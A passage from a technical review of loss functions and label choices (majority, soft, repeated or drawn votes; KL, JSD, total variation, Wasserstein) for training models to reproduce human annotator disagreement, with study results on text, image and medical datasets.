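Forward KL and cross-entropy have identical gradients, so the 1.2-point gap between them is a rough estimate of how much scores vary by chance, even when averaged over ten runs. Reverse KL's lead on this task is larger, but on part-of-speech tagging the three losses were often within a few tenths of a point. Fornaciari and colleagues found no significant difference between them. They also measured only how well the models predicted the correct label, because they considered distances between distributions too hard to interpret. Reverse KL favours confident predictions, which may help when there is a single correct answer but hurt when the goal is to match disagreement among annotators.

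Later studies score models against the whole split and start from much larger pretrained language models.

### Fourteen methods on six datasets

Kurniawan and colleagues ran the broadest comparison.

| Dataset | What annotators judged | Items | Annotators per item | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HS-Brexit | hate speech in tweets | 1,000 | 6.0 | 2 |
| MD-Agreement | offensiveness of tweets | 10,000 | 5.0 | 2 |
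| ArMIS | misogyny in Arabic tweets | 1,000 | 3.0 | 2 |
| ChaosNLI | natural language inference | 3,000 | 100 | 3 |
| MFRC | moral sentiment | 18,000 | 3.4 | 8 |
| TAG | area of law behind a request for legal help | 11,000 | 5.5 | 33 |

On MFRC and TAG, annotators could choose several categories for one text, so the shares don't have to add up to 100%. The researchers trained a small model of about 100 million parameters on every dataset, and the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 on all but the Arabic one. They replaced LLaMA's output layer with one that outputs a raw score for each category, so the model classified text instead of generating it.

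Six of the 14 methods matter most here:

- Majority voting trains on the majority label and serves as the baseline.
- Repeated labelling turns every annotator's label into a separate training example, so a tweet with five labels appears five times.
- Soft labelling trains on the vote shares with cross-entropy.
- The JSD method uses Jensen-Shannon divergence as the loss.
- The soft micro F1 method maximises 2 Σ min(p, q) / Σ (p + q), where p is the human share, q is the predicted share, and both sums run over all items and labels. When each item gets one label, this equals soft accuracy, so the loss is total variation.
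- The soft macro F1 method calculates the same ratio for each label separately and averages the results, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

The other eight methods include some that weight items by how often their annotators side with the majority, some that have a separate output for each annotator, and one whose loss counts only the annotation to which the model gives the highest probability. That loss falls to zero if the model puts all its probability on any label that at least one person chose. This method did consistently worse than majority voting on ChaosNLI.

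Two of the six test scores, accuracy and ordinary macro F1, compare predictions with majority labels. The other four (soft accuracy or soft micro F1, soft macro F1, one minus JSD, and entropy correlation) use the full distribution of human labels. There are 78 combinations of dataset, model and score, counting the two parts of ChaosNLI separately. The table shows how often each method clearly beat majority voting, worked out from the exceptions that Kurniawan and colleagues list.

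| Test scores | Combinations | Repeated labelling won | Soft labelling won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using majority labels | 26 | 19 | 18 |
| Using the full split | 52 | 49 | 50 |
| All | 78 | 68 | 68 |

Repeated or soft labelling was among the top methods in 70 of the 78 combinations. Training on majority labels was competitive mainly on scores that also use majority labels.

Repeated and soft labelling matched or beat the model trained on the test measure in 23 of 26 cases. Half of the cases tested JSD and half tested soft accuracy or soft micro F1. The researchers had expected models to do best on the measure they optimised, but this happened only in three cases, all from MFRC. Averaged over everything, training on JSD ranked third among the methods, soft macro F1 sixth and soft micro F1 eighth.

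These counts overstate the independent evidence, because each trained model appears under six scores and there are only 13 pairings of dataset and model. The tuning may also have disadvantaged the direct methods, because Kurniawan and colleagues chose settings for the small models by the geometric mean of several scores rather than the score each method was optimising, and used default settings for LLaMA. The result still holds across small and large panels, crowds and experts, and two very different model sizes.

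### Repeated labels against soft labels

Repeated and soft labelling have the same target, because summing −log q over the m labels on one item gives m times the cross-entropy between its soft label s and the prediction q. In practice, repeated labelling makes many more updates, gives more weight to items with larger panels, and adds noise, since each update follows one person's answer. *Same Target, Different Basins* gives the variance of that noise in the gradient as 1 − Σs², so the variance is zero for unanimous items and largest for contested ones.

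Soft labelling and repeated labelling usually performed alike, but soft labelling did better on the Arabic dataset, and repeated labelling did better with LLaMA on HS-Brexit and ChaosNLI. More updates don't explain repeated labelling's advantage with LLaMA, because training longer on soft labels didn't help. Kurniawan and colleagues suggest that a large model benefits from being free to fit one answer at a time, but they didn't test this. The noise in repeated labelling might also make the model less likely to memorise soft labels.

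Repeated labelling takes a lot of compute when panels are large. On ChaosNLI, it makes the training set 100 times larger, which is hard to justify for a small model that learns just as well from soft labels.

### Why training on the test measure can lose

The formulas suggest why direct optimisation did so poorly, though Kurniawan and colleagues don't test this explanation. Suppose 60% of a panel call a comment hateful. The table shows the size of the gradient with respect to the model's raw score for "hateful" when the model predicts 40% and when it predicts 1%.

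| Loss | Prediction of 40% | Prediction of 1% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.200 | 0.590 | 3 times larger |
| JSD | 0.049 | 0.019 | 2.6 times smaller |
| Soft Brier | 0.192 | 0.023 | 8 times smaller |
| Total variation | 0.240 | 0.010 | 24 times smaller |

The change in gradient along each row matters more than the differences between rows, because a higher learning rate can make up for a small gradient. A prediction of 1% is much worse than one of 40%, but only cross-entropy gives it a stronger correction. The softmax is nearly flat when a probability is close to 0 or 1, which shrinks the gradient of every loss in the table except cross-entropy, whose logarithm cancels the effect. A model trained on total variation can therefore get stuck in a confident mistake.

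Something like this seems to have happened on HS-Brexit. The small model trained on soft micro F1 gave one label, presumably "hateful", zero probability on every test tweet. On the legal dataset, the same method scored far below repeated labelling on soft micro F1, even though it was optimising that measure. Kurniawan and colleagues blame the imbalance between common and rare labels, which fits the theory. If most panels contain no votes for "hateful", total variation favours predicting zero, and the vanishing gradient then makes it hard for the model to raise its prediction for the exceptions.

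Soft macro F1 avoided the collapse because a label that always gets zero probability contributes an F1 of zero to the average. But the measure is also biased. In the earlier population, where 10% of people call an answer unsafe and five people label each item, a model that must give the same prediction to many such items maximizes soft macro F1 by predicting 20% unsafe.

Small panels should in principle help a model trained on total variation, because the test score has the same bias towards the median panel result, but that median is hard to learn because it changes in steps. With five annotators, it jumps from 0% to 20% when the population's dissent passes 13%, and stays there until dissent passes 31%. A network trained on cross-entropy only has to learn the average, which rises smoothly.

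Some models do benefit from the bias. The organisers of the 2025 round of the contest on predicting annotators' splits scored yes/no ratings of irony by Manhattan distance. Huang, Abeynayake and Cui (2025), in *PromotionGo at LeWiDi-2025*, compared cross-entropy, KL divergence and Manhattan distance as losses and found that Manhattan distance worked best for this score. According to *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, their system tied for first place on the irony data, with a distance of 0.428 against 0.422 for the other winner. The data had about five annotators per item, so a model could do well by predicting too little dissent. The result is good evidence about how to win the contest, but it doesn't show that training with Manhattan distance recovers the population split.

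Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, also found that training on the test measure gave better results on the contest's six-point sarcasm ratings. RoBERTa reached a Wasserstein distance of 0.800 when trained on that distance and 0.831 when trained on a version of JSD for ordered labels (lower is better). They didn't try plain cross-entropy on this dataset.

Sawkar and colleagues (2025), in *LPI-RIT at LeWiDi-2025*, report consistent gains from optimising for distributional measures, but over a weak starting point. On all three datasets they entered, their system scored worse than a baseline that predicted the most frequent split of annotators' labels in the training data for every item.

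### Three soft losses on hate speech

Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) compared losses in *CROWD-CALIBRATOR* to choose one for a larger project on when a model should decline to answer. They trained two sizes of RoBERTa five times with each loss on HateXplain, a set of social media posts with three annotations each, and measured ECE, in percentage points, against majority labels.

| Loss | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
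|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, majority labels | 9.67 | 10.63 |
| Cross-entropy, soft labels | 4.55 | 5.50 |
| Squared error, soft labels | 4.65 | 5.30 |
| JSD, soft labels | 3.21 | 3.73 |

All three soft losses also gave higher accuracy than the majority-label loss, and their predictions were closer to the annotators' split. JSD had the lowest ECE, so Khurana and colleagues used it for the rest of their soft-label experiments.

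That choice is questionable, because JSD's bias towards confident predictions can lower ECE when the correct answers are majority labels. Suppose 80% of people would call a post hateful, three people label it, and a softmax converts their votes into a soft label, as it did in this study. With two labels, a unanimous vote becomes 95/5 and a two-to-one vote becomes 73/27. Over many similar posts, cross-entropy and squared error lead the model to predict the average of these targets, about 79% hateful, while JSD leads it to predict about 83%. The majority label is "hateful" 90% of the time, so JSD's prediction is closer to the majority labels but further from the population's 80%.

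The measured results fit this account. Cross-entropy and squared error, which share an optimum, have almost the same ECE. Khurana and colleagues also observed that the models trained on soft losses tended to be underconfident, which is expected if they match a genuine split and ECE is computed with majority labels. Testing against larger panels would show whether JSD actually did better.

None of this produced a model that identified contested posts. When the researchers trained RoBERTa-large with JSD on 41,832 posts from HateXplain and a second hate speech dataset, its predictions were somewhat less confident overall, but still often confident on posts that had divided the annotators. The researchers suspected that one to five annotators per post were too few to learn from.

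### Whether forward KL is the only consistent choice

Singh and colleagues argue that when disagreement is genuine, the annotators' split is the correct target and forward KL is the "only choice" consistent with that view. To test the claim about the target, they trained small classifiers on fixed representations from larger models. They compared soft and majority labels on ChaosNLI, the POPQUORN politeness dataset, and 1,103 CIFAR-10H images selected to cover different levels of disagreement.

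| Dataset | Annotators per item | KL, majority labels | KL, soft labels | Reduction in KL | Rise in entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 100 | 0.367 | 0.319 | 13% | 119% |
| POPQUORN | 6.7 | 0.430 | 0.361 | 16% | 24% |
| CIFAR-10H subset | 50 | 0.596 | 0.406 | 32% | 40% |

Soft labels reduced KL divergence on all three datasets, by an average of 20%, and the differences were far too large to be chance. The paper states an average of 32%, but that is the figure for the images alone. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on ChaosNLI and didn't change significantly on the other two.

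Even after the gains from soft labels, the entropy correlation on ChaosNLI was only 0.284, compared with 0.643 for Kohli's model. Kohli adjusted the whole network, which had already learned natural language inference, while Singh and colleagues trained only a small layer on top of general-purpose text representations. The test items differed, but the gap suggests that soft labels can't make up for a representation that contains little information about why people disagree.

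The second half of the claim is wrong, because the soft Brier score is also lowest at the human split. For a split of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), it is zero when the prediction matches and 0.26 when the prediction is (1, 0, 0). The soft Brier score and Cramér distance also both recover the population split from small panels, so at least three losses are consistent with treating the split as the target. Singh and colleagues trained every model with cross-entropy, so their experiments support soft labels over majority labels but don't compare soft losses.

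There are still good reasons to prefer forward KL. Its gradient stays large when a model is confidently wrong, and it penalises a missed minority more heavily than the soft Brier score does. Neither advantage was visible in the ECE results for hate speech, where cross-entropy and squared error scored nearly the same.

### Which scores match lawyers' preferences

A score is more useful if it favours predictions that knowledgeable people also prefer. Kurniawan and colleagues tested whether scores do this on the legal dataset, with the help of 18 practising lawyers. Each lawyer read a request for help and picked the relevant areas of law, then saw the predictions of two models and chose the more accurate one, both or neither. The researchers used the roughly 1,200 comparisons to calculate a preference score for each of 13 training methods, then measured how well each test score correlated with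 the preference scores.

| Test score | Correlation, RoBERTa | Correlation, LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Micro F1 (majority labels) | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Macro F1 (majority labels) | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| Soft micro F1 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Soft macro F1 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| One minus JSD | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Entropy correlation | 0.34 | 0.13 |

Kurniawan and colleagues conclude that soft micro F1 and JSD are among the best scores. The evidence is thin, because each correlation is calculated from at most 13 methods. The 95% interval for JSD's RoBERTa correlation of 0.67 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9, which includes all the other RoBERTa correlations. None of the LLaMA correlations is statistically significant. For RoBERTa, ordinary micro F1 did as well as its soft version, so the lawyers' choices are no reason to prefer the full split.

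The lawyers' preferences among training methods changed with the model. Soft macro F1 was their favourite for RoBERTa but their least favourite for LLaMA. With LLaMA, they preferred majority voting to repeated labelling.

Entropy correlation did worst, but this was an unsuitable test for it. A lawyer comparing two predictions for one request can't tell whether a model is more uncertain on contested requests than on clear ones. The display also hid any area of law with a probability of 10% or less, so the lawyers couldn't reward a model for representing small minorities.

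The legal data shows how JSD can make a model look better than it is. RoBERTa trained on majority labels scored 0.985 on one minus JSD, but only 0.645 on soft micro F1. The JSD score averages over all 33 areas of law, and the model and the lawyers agree that most of them are irrelevant. Those agreements don't raise soft micro F1, because an area to which neither the lawyers nor the model assign any probability adds nothing to the sums used to compute it.

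### Large language models

A larger model can represent disagreement worse than a small one. When Kurniawan and colleagues trained on majority labels, LLaMA had a lower entropy correlation than the small model on MD-Agreement (0.22 against 0.38), HS-Brexit (0.33 against 0.47), the legal data (0.28 against 0.39) and MFRC (0.35 against 0.40). It did better only on the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, where both correlations were close to zero. The untuned settings may have lowered LLaMA's scores, but size alone didn't compensate for labels that leave out minority views.

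Large models can also predict a split without training on the dataset. Ignatev and colleagues gave GPT-4o ten examples of one annotator's labels, asked it to predict that annotator's label for a new item, and combined the predictions for all the annotators into a soft label. On the sarcasm ratings, the Wasserstein distance was 0.792, barely better than the 0.800 from RoBERTa trained to minimize that distance. On irony, GPT-4o's Manhattan distance was 0.466, worse than the 0.428 from Huang and colleagues' much smaller model. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 0.691, about the same as random predictions, which Ignatev and colleagues attribute to poor support for several of the nine languages. These large models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

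The contest's overall winner combined both approaches. The team trained a large language model on more than 40 datasets rich in disagreement, trained it again on each contest dataset, and gave it examples from each annotator. In the team's own tests, those examples produced large gains, while information about annotators' demographics made almost no difference. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the contest rewarded systems for learning the habits of known individuals. The results don't show how well those systems would predict the split of a new panel.

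## Training comparisons on images

Studies of text have compared many losses on the same labels. Researchers working with images have mostly kept cross-entropy, or the equivalent KL divergence, and varied the training labels, using majority labels, soft labels or individual votes. They have also used Jensen-Shannon divergence, but usually to make a network ignore unusual labels rather than reproduce them.

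### The first results on CIFAR-10H

Peterson and colleagues tested whether training on human splits helps a network classify unfamiliar images. They trained eight convolutional network designs, the standard type for images at the time, on either CIFAR-10H's splits or the original single labels. The test sets ranged from other CIFAR-10 photographs to "ImageNet-Far", where a zebra counts as a horse and a gazelle as a deer.

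| Test images | Accuracy, single labels | Accuracy, human splits | Cross-entropy, single labels | Cross-entropy, human splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Cross-entropy here depends only on the probability a network gives the correct category. It improved far more than accuracy did because the networks trained on the split of human labels were much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

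Any softening of the labels might have had this effect, so Peterson and colleagues ran a second experiment. They first trained the networks on CIFAR-10's 50,000 ordinary training images, then trained them further on the CIFAR-10H images with five kinds of target. The table gives the cross-entropies for each kind of target, averaged over the eight networks. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of 2,000 similar photographs that other researchers collected later.

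| Target in the second stage | Against human splits | Against original labels | On CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original single label | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Mixup (blends pairs of images and their labels) | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Average split for the category | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| The image's own split | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| One vote drawn from that split each time | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.37 |

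Training on category averages gives every cat photograph the same target, which reflects how often people mistake cats for dogs but nothing about the particular photograph. These averages produced about two thirds of the improvement in matching human splits, and the rest required each image's own votes. Kohli objects that this line of research never systematically tested label smoothing, which needs no human votes. Category averages are probably a harder baseline to beat, though, because smoothing treats a truck and a dog as equally likely mistakes for a cat.

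The paper's title also claims robustness, but the evidence for that is weaker. The researchers attacked the networks by changing every pixel slightly in the direction that most increased the loss. Average accuracy was 20.8% for networks tuned on single labels and 24.5% for those tuned on human splits, and cross-entropy was 5.7 and 2.8 respectively. But a less confident network has a lower cross-entropy on its mistakes even without an attack. A stronger attack, which repeats the step many times, reduced accuracy to 0% and 1%.

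### Ten experts on satellite images

In *Going Beyond One-Hot Encoding in Classification*, Koller, Kauermann and Zhu (2022) used satellite images that ten remote-sensing experts had sorted by type of urban area, such as "compact low-rise" or "sparsely built". They trained one network on the majority labels with cross-entropy and another on the distribution of the experts' votes with KL divergence, then tested both on cities not in the training data. They also tried label smoothing and temperature scaling on each. The table gives averages over five runs, with ECE in percentage points.

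| Training labels | Adjustment | Cross-entropy with expert split | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | none | 1.38 | 9.79 |
| Majority | smoothing | 1.23 | 7.33 |
| Majority | temperature scaling | 1.17 | 4.15 |
| Majority | both | 1.18 | 3.21 |
| Soft | none | 1.21 | 5.80 |
| Soft | smoothing | 1.08 | 8.31 |
| Soft | temperature scaling | 1.07 | 5.89 |
| Soft | both | 1.05 | 4.21 |

Without adjustment, the soft-label network clearly did better than the majority-label network. But temperature scaling brought the majority-label network's cross-entropy to 1.17, slightly better than that of the unadjusted soft-label network, so much of the benefit of soft labels came from reducing overconfidence. When both networks got the same adjustment, the soft-label network's cross-entropy was still 0.10 to 0.17 lower. ECE, measured against majority labels, was again best for a different model, the majority-label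 network with both adjustments.

KL divergence and cross-entropy have identical gradients, so the study by Koller and colleagues compares labels, not losses. For the same reason, they are wrong to find it notable that the soft-label network had the lower cross-entropy "even though" they trained it with KL divergence. The study also has fewer independent panels than images, because the experts voted on larger outlined areas and every image cut from an area inherited the same ten votes.

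### One vote at a time

A soft label stays the same in every epoch (one pass through the training images). The alternative is to draw one vote from the image's panel at the start of each epoch, so a photograph with a 90/10 split between cat and dog has the target "cat" in about nine epochs out of ten.

As with repeated labelling, the expected loss and the average gradient are the same as with the soft label, but the individual steps differ. Suppose the network already predicts 90/10. With the soft label, the gradient is zero. With a drawn vote, it is (−0.1, 0.1) for "cat" and (0.9, −0.9) for "dog". These average to zero, but their average squared length is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.18. This is the gradient variance that drawing votes adds, 1 − Σs². It reaches 0.5 when two labels divide a panel evenly.

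In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested the effect of this noise. They trained a small convolutional network from scratch on 8,000 CIFAR-10H images and tested it on the other 2,000. The table shows averages over ten runs. Their main score was cross-entropy with the human split, which they call soft negative log-likelihood.

| Training target | Cross-entropy | Soft Brier | Entropy correlation (by rank) | Accuracy |
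|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.728 | 0.194 | 0.290 | 85.7% |
| Smoothed label | 0.626 | 0.179 | 0.212 | 85.9% |
| Mixup | 0.553 | 0.150 | 0.250 | 88.2% |
| Soft label | 0.510 | 0.155 | 0.391 | 86.9% |
| One drawn vote per epoch | 0.505 | 0.155 | 0.395 | 87.0% |

With full panels of about 51 people, drawn votes and soft labels tied on every score. Smoothing closed almost half of the gap in cross-entropy between majority and soft labels, but it lowered the entropy correlation, as it did in most of Kohli's text experiments. Mixup had the best soft Brier score, though the margin was small enough to be chance. Someone who looked only at that score might choose mixup, even though it never uses the minority's votes and is worse than plain majority labels at finding contested images.

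Gheibi and Ghazizadeh then simulated smaller panels by drawing 5 to 50 votes per image from the full split. They added a third method, which uses one vote per epoch and cycles through the available votes in a fixed shuffled order. They ran this method with two different orders. The table shows cross-entropy with the full human split.

| Votes per image | Soft label | Drawn votes | Cycling, first order | Cycling, second order |
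|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 | 0.556 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 | 0.539 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 | 0.508 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 | 0.523 |

Single votes did better than soft labels in all 12 comparisons. This is probably because a soft label made from five votes contains a lot of sampling error, which a network can memorise when it is trained on the same target for 200 epochs. Targets that keep changing are harder to memorise. In a separate test, cross-entropy was 0.503 when the researchers drew a new vote every epoch, 0.546 when they kept each vote for five epochs, and 0.669 when they kept it for 50. The advantage of single votes was also larger on images where the small panel's split was further from the full panel's, though the relationship was weak.

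The evidence is suggestive at best. Each cell averages only five runs, and with five pairs the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/32, or about 0.031. None of the 12 comparisons remains significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. They also aren't independent, because each row uses the same soft-label runs. The soft-label score got worse between 25 and 50 votes, from 0.539 to 0.563, although more votes should have improved it. That change is about as large as the advantage in question. The experiment also covers just one dataset and one network, and real small panels may differ from random draws from a large panel.

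Drawing or cycling through votes adds almost no computation because each epoch has the same number of images as before. Repeated labelling, by contrast, made ChaosNLI 100 times larger. In Peterson and colleagues' experiment, training on drawn votes matched training on soft labels on the human splits and did slightly better on CIFAR-10.1 in six of the eight networks.

As a control, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh gave each image the panel of another image chosen at random. Accuracy fell to 12% and cross-entropy rose to 2.297, almost the 2.303 (ln 10) of a network that gives all ten categories the same probability. The right overall amount of disagreement is therefore not enough, but this control was bound to fail because the shuffling also hid each image's category. Shuffling panels only among images of the same category, such as cats, would have better tested whether the network needs each image's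 own split. Peterson and colleagues' category averages come close to that test, and they did worse than the images' own splits (0.39 against 0.31).

### Jensen-Shannon divergence as protection against wrong labels

In *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Englesson and Azizpour (2021) assume instead that every image has one correct label and that some labels in the data are wrong. They want a network to learn the correct labels despite the wrong ones.

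Their loss is a version of JSD with an adjustable weight π. The midpoint becomes πe + (1 − π)q, where e puts all its probability on the given label, and the two KL terms get weights π and 1 − π. After rescaling, the loss approaches cross-entropy as π approaches 0 and total variation as π approaches 1.

Total variation resists random label errors because its sum over all possible labels is constant. For a single label it equals one minus the probability predicted for that label, so with ten categories the sum is always 9. If 40% of labels change to one of the other nine at random, the expected loss is 0.4 plus 0.556 times the loss on correct labels, so the same prediction minimises the expected loss and the loss on correct labels. Cross-entropy lacks this property because its sum changes with the prediction and has no upper limit. The sum for JSD varies between fixed limits, and Englesson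 and Azizpour prove that this restricts the harm wrong labels can do.

Total variation's weak gradients make it hard to train with, so Englesson and Azizpour look for a loss between it and cross-entropy. Their generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) loss also penalises differences among the network's predictions for several altered copies of each image. When 40% of CIFAR-10's labels were random errors, the accuracy of a network trained with cross-entropy fell from 95.8% to 87.7%. A network trained with generalised cross-entropy, the existing loss they consider most similar to JSD, reached 92.8%. They report that generalised JSD achieves state-of-the-art accuracy across several kinds and rates of error, most visibly on a harder dataset with 100 categories.

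### How a bounded loss weakens a dissenting vote

The same resistance is harmful when the unusual label is a real opinion. Suppose nine people in ten call a photograph a cat and one calls it a dog. The network trains on one vote at a time and currently gives "dog" a probability of 1%, when it should give 10%.

For the "dog" vote, cross-entropy is 4.6 when the model gives "dog" a probability of 1% and 6.9 at 0.1%, and it keeps rising as the probability falls. Ordinary JSD is 0.665 at 1% and 0.689 at 0.1%, and it cannot exceed 0.693. Near that ceiling, a small change in the raw score hardly changes the loss, so the gradient is small. The table shows how strongly each vote moves the raw score for "dog".

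| Loss | One "dog" vote, upwards | Each "cat" vote, downwards | Nine "cat" votes together | Net direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.09 | up |
| Soft Brier | 0.039 | 0.0004 | 0.004 | up |
| JSD | 0.023 | 0.0035 | 0.031 | down |
| Total variation | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.089 | down |

Cross-entropy raises a prediction of 1% until it reaches 10%, because the dissenting vote outweighs the other nine. JSD gives the nine votes more influence, so it lowers the same prediction towards 0.2%, even though 1% was already too low.

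Whether nine "cat" votes outweigh one "dog" vote depends on the ratio between the gradients for each kind of vote, not just on whether the loss has a ceiling. At a predicted "dog" probability of 1%, a "dog" vote has 99 times the effect of a "cat" vote under cross-entropy or the soft Brier score, 6.6 times under JSD, and the same effect under total variation. Nine "cat" votes therefore outweigh the "dog" vote under JSD and total variation, but not under cross-entropy or the soft Brier score. The soft Brier score also has a ceiling and a small gradient for the "dog" vote, but its gradient for a "cat" vote is smaller still.

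Training with Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) leads a model to ignore rare labels. This helps when someone labeled an image "dog" by clicking the wrong button, but it also discards the labels of a tenth of people who really do see a dog. Good results for JSD in experiments with wrong labels are therefore no reason to use it for matching human disagreement, and may be a reason to avoid it.

Xie, He and colleagues (2025) applied JSD to ambiguous images in *Learning from Ambiguous Data with Hard Labels*. They blended photographs from different categories and gave each blended image one label, drawn at random in proportion to the mixture. Average accuracy across four such datasets was 48.8% with cross-entropy, 55.5% with JSD, and 61.6% with their own method. Their method makes a separate yes/no prediction for each category and uses a JSD whose weight changes at random during training. The same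 method with KL divergence reached 60.8%, so most of the gain over JSD alone came from the separate predictions.

However, Xie and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary, unblended photographs. That doesn't measure whether a network predicts 60/40 when it sees a 60/40 blend of a cat and a dog, which is what a model of human disagreement should learn to do. They also call a single label drawn from the mixture a biased approximation of it, but such a label is unbiased, though very noisy.

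### Medical scans with several experts

Medical researchers often train networks to mark a region, such as a tumour, by labelling every pixel. They usually evaluate the result with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined size. One minus this score is also a common training loss, but it works badly with soft labels. If a share s of experts mark a pixel as tumour and the network predicts q, the score for that pixel is 2sq/(s + q). When half the experts mark the pixel, the correct prediction of 50% scores 0.5, while a prediction of 100% scores 0.67. *Using Soft Labels to Model Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2021) rejects the Dice loss for averaged expert labels and uses cross-entropy instead.

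Lemay, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Label fusion and training methods for reliable representation of inter-rater uncertainty*, compared training methods on two sets of MRI scans, one with four experts per scan and one with seven. Networks trained with the Dice loss showed the expected overconfidence, underestimating the experts' disagreement, whereas networks trained on averaged labels with a regression loss overestimated it. The two set-ups also differed in their final layer and in how they processed the labels, so the loss may not be the only cause.

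A larger experiment separates the effect of the labels from the effect of the loss more cleanly. Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025), in *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, had three pathologists mark tissue patterns such as "poorly formed glands" on each of 1,015 images. Each pattern belongs to one of three grades of prostate cancer. The researchers trained networks to predict the patterns, then converted the predictions to grades. With cross-entropy loss, the Dice score averaged equally over the classes was 0.625 for soft labels and 0.168 for majority labels, over three runs each.

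The gap is so large partly because the pathologists often disagreed about the detailed patterns. On 13.6% of the tissue pixels no pattern had a unique majority, so the majority-label networks could not use those pixels, and rare patterns seldom won a vote. When the researchers trained networks directly on the three grades, where 97.5% of pixels had a unique majority, soft and majority labels did about equally well.

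Mittmann and colleagues also compared cross-entropy with a Dice loss adapted to soft labels. After conversion to grades, the adapted loss gave the lower Manhattan distance from the pathologists' split, but it did not give the lowest distance on the detailed patterns. Manhattan distance is a poor measure here because, with three experts per image, it rewards predicting the median panel result. Determining which loss better recovers the range of expert opinion would require larger panels, at least for the test images.

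*Dice Semimetric Losses* (2023) tested another Dice loss for soft labels on scans with three to seven experts. Averaged expert labels beat majority votes and one randomly selected expert, the reverse of the small-panel result on CIFAR-10H. The scan datasets have only 24 to 55 cases each and the losses are different, so the best way to use a handful of votes may depend on the task.

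## Ordered rating scales and Wasserstein measures

Some rating scales are ordered, such as cancer grades, which run from less to more aggressive, and ratings of harm or sarcasm. Suppose everyone on a panel rates a chatbot's answer as severely harmful. Two models each put 60% on "severe", but the first puts the other 40% on "moderate" and the second puts it on "mild". The second model is further from the panel's rating, but KL divergence, JSD and total variation give both models the same score because they ignore order. If adjacent ratings are one unit apart, the Wasserstein distance is 0.4 for the first model and 0.8 for the second.

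The second model's distance is twice as large because its misplaced 40% has to cross two boundaries instead of one. The cumulative gap at each boundary is the net amount that must cross it, so the absolute gaps add up to the distance when neighbouring labels are one step apart. If a step is longer, its gap is multiplied by the step's length.

### The first Wasserstein loss

In *Learning with a Wasserstein Loss*, Frogner, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained what was, to their knowledge, the first classifier to use the Wasserstein distance as its loss. They wanted a loss for labels that resemble each other, such as "Siberian husky" and "Eskimo dog", but don't necessarily form a scale.

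Without a scale, there are no cumulative shares to compare, so the exact distance requires finding the transport plan that moves probability the shortest average distance. A plan is a table of how much probability moves from each predicted label to each target label, with rows that add up to the prediction and columns that add up to the target. Finding the best plan for every example at every update is slow, so Frogner and colleagues used an approximation that slightly favours plans with many routes. Their algorithm starts from a table with large entries for short routes and alternately rescales the rows and columns until both sets of totals are right. The row multipliers also give the gradient. In their experiment on photographs, they ran ten rounds of rescaling per update.

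They first tested the loss on an artificial problem in which the labels were points on a square grid, from 3×3 to 7×7. They moved 10% to 90% of the training labels to a neighbouring point, then measured how far each model's top prediction lay from the true point. At every noise level, the model trained on Wasserstein distance made predictions closer to the true point than the model trained on KL divergence did.

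This is a good result for correcting errors, but it doesn't carry over to disagreement, because the test measures whether a model finds the centre of the labels, not whether it learns their spread. At 90% noise, a point in the middle of the grid keeps 10% of its own labels, and each of its four neighbours gets 22.5%. A model that learned this split perfectly would rank a neighbour first and so do badly on the test. The true point still has the shortest average distance to the labels, 0.90 against 1.19 for a neighbour, so a model that minimises Wasserstein distance predicts it.

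Frogner and colleagues then trained a model to suggest tags for Flickr photographs, with 1,000 possible tags and distances between tags based on word meanings. A weighted sum of Wasserstein distance and KL divergence worked best as the loss. For a photograph that its owner had tagged "street", "parade" and "dragon", the model trained with the combined loss produced "people", "protest" and "parade", while the one trained with KL alone produced "music", "car" and "band". More weight on Wasserstein distance brought the suggestions closer in meaning to the owner's tags, but the exact tags sometimes ranked lower.

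They don't establish why KL helped, but part of the reason may be that its gradient stays large when a model is confidently wrong. The sum is still not a proper score, because the Wasserstein term pulls the best prediction away from the population split.

### Squaring the gaps

Earth mover's distance is another name for Wasserstein distance. *Squared Earth Mover's Distance-based Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks* (Hou, Yu and Samaras, 2016) proposed summing the squares of the cumulative gaps instead of their absolute values. The paper calls this sum the exact squared earth mover's distance, which is wrong. If all the probability has to move three steps, the Wasserstein distance is 3 and its square is 9, but the three squared gaps add up to 3.

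The squared formula that Hou and colleagues use is the Cramér distance, which forecasters call the ranked probability score. Mistaking it for Wasserstein distance is harmless and even helpful for anyone modelling disagreement because, unlike Wasserstein distance, it is proper. Hou and colleagues squared for a more practical reason, because it usually makes training faster.

The loss was tested on 26,000 photographs of faces in eight age groups. The table shows how often each network picked the right group and how often it was off by at most one group.

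| Network | Exact, cross-entropy | Exact, squared loss | Within one, cross-entropy | Within one, squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small AlexNet | 53.0% | 57.0% | 85.7% | 90.4% |
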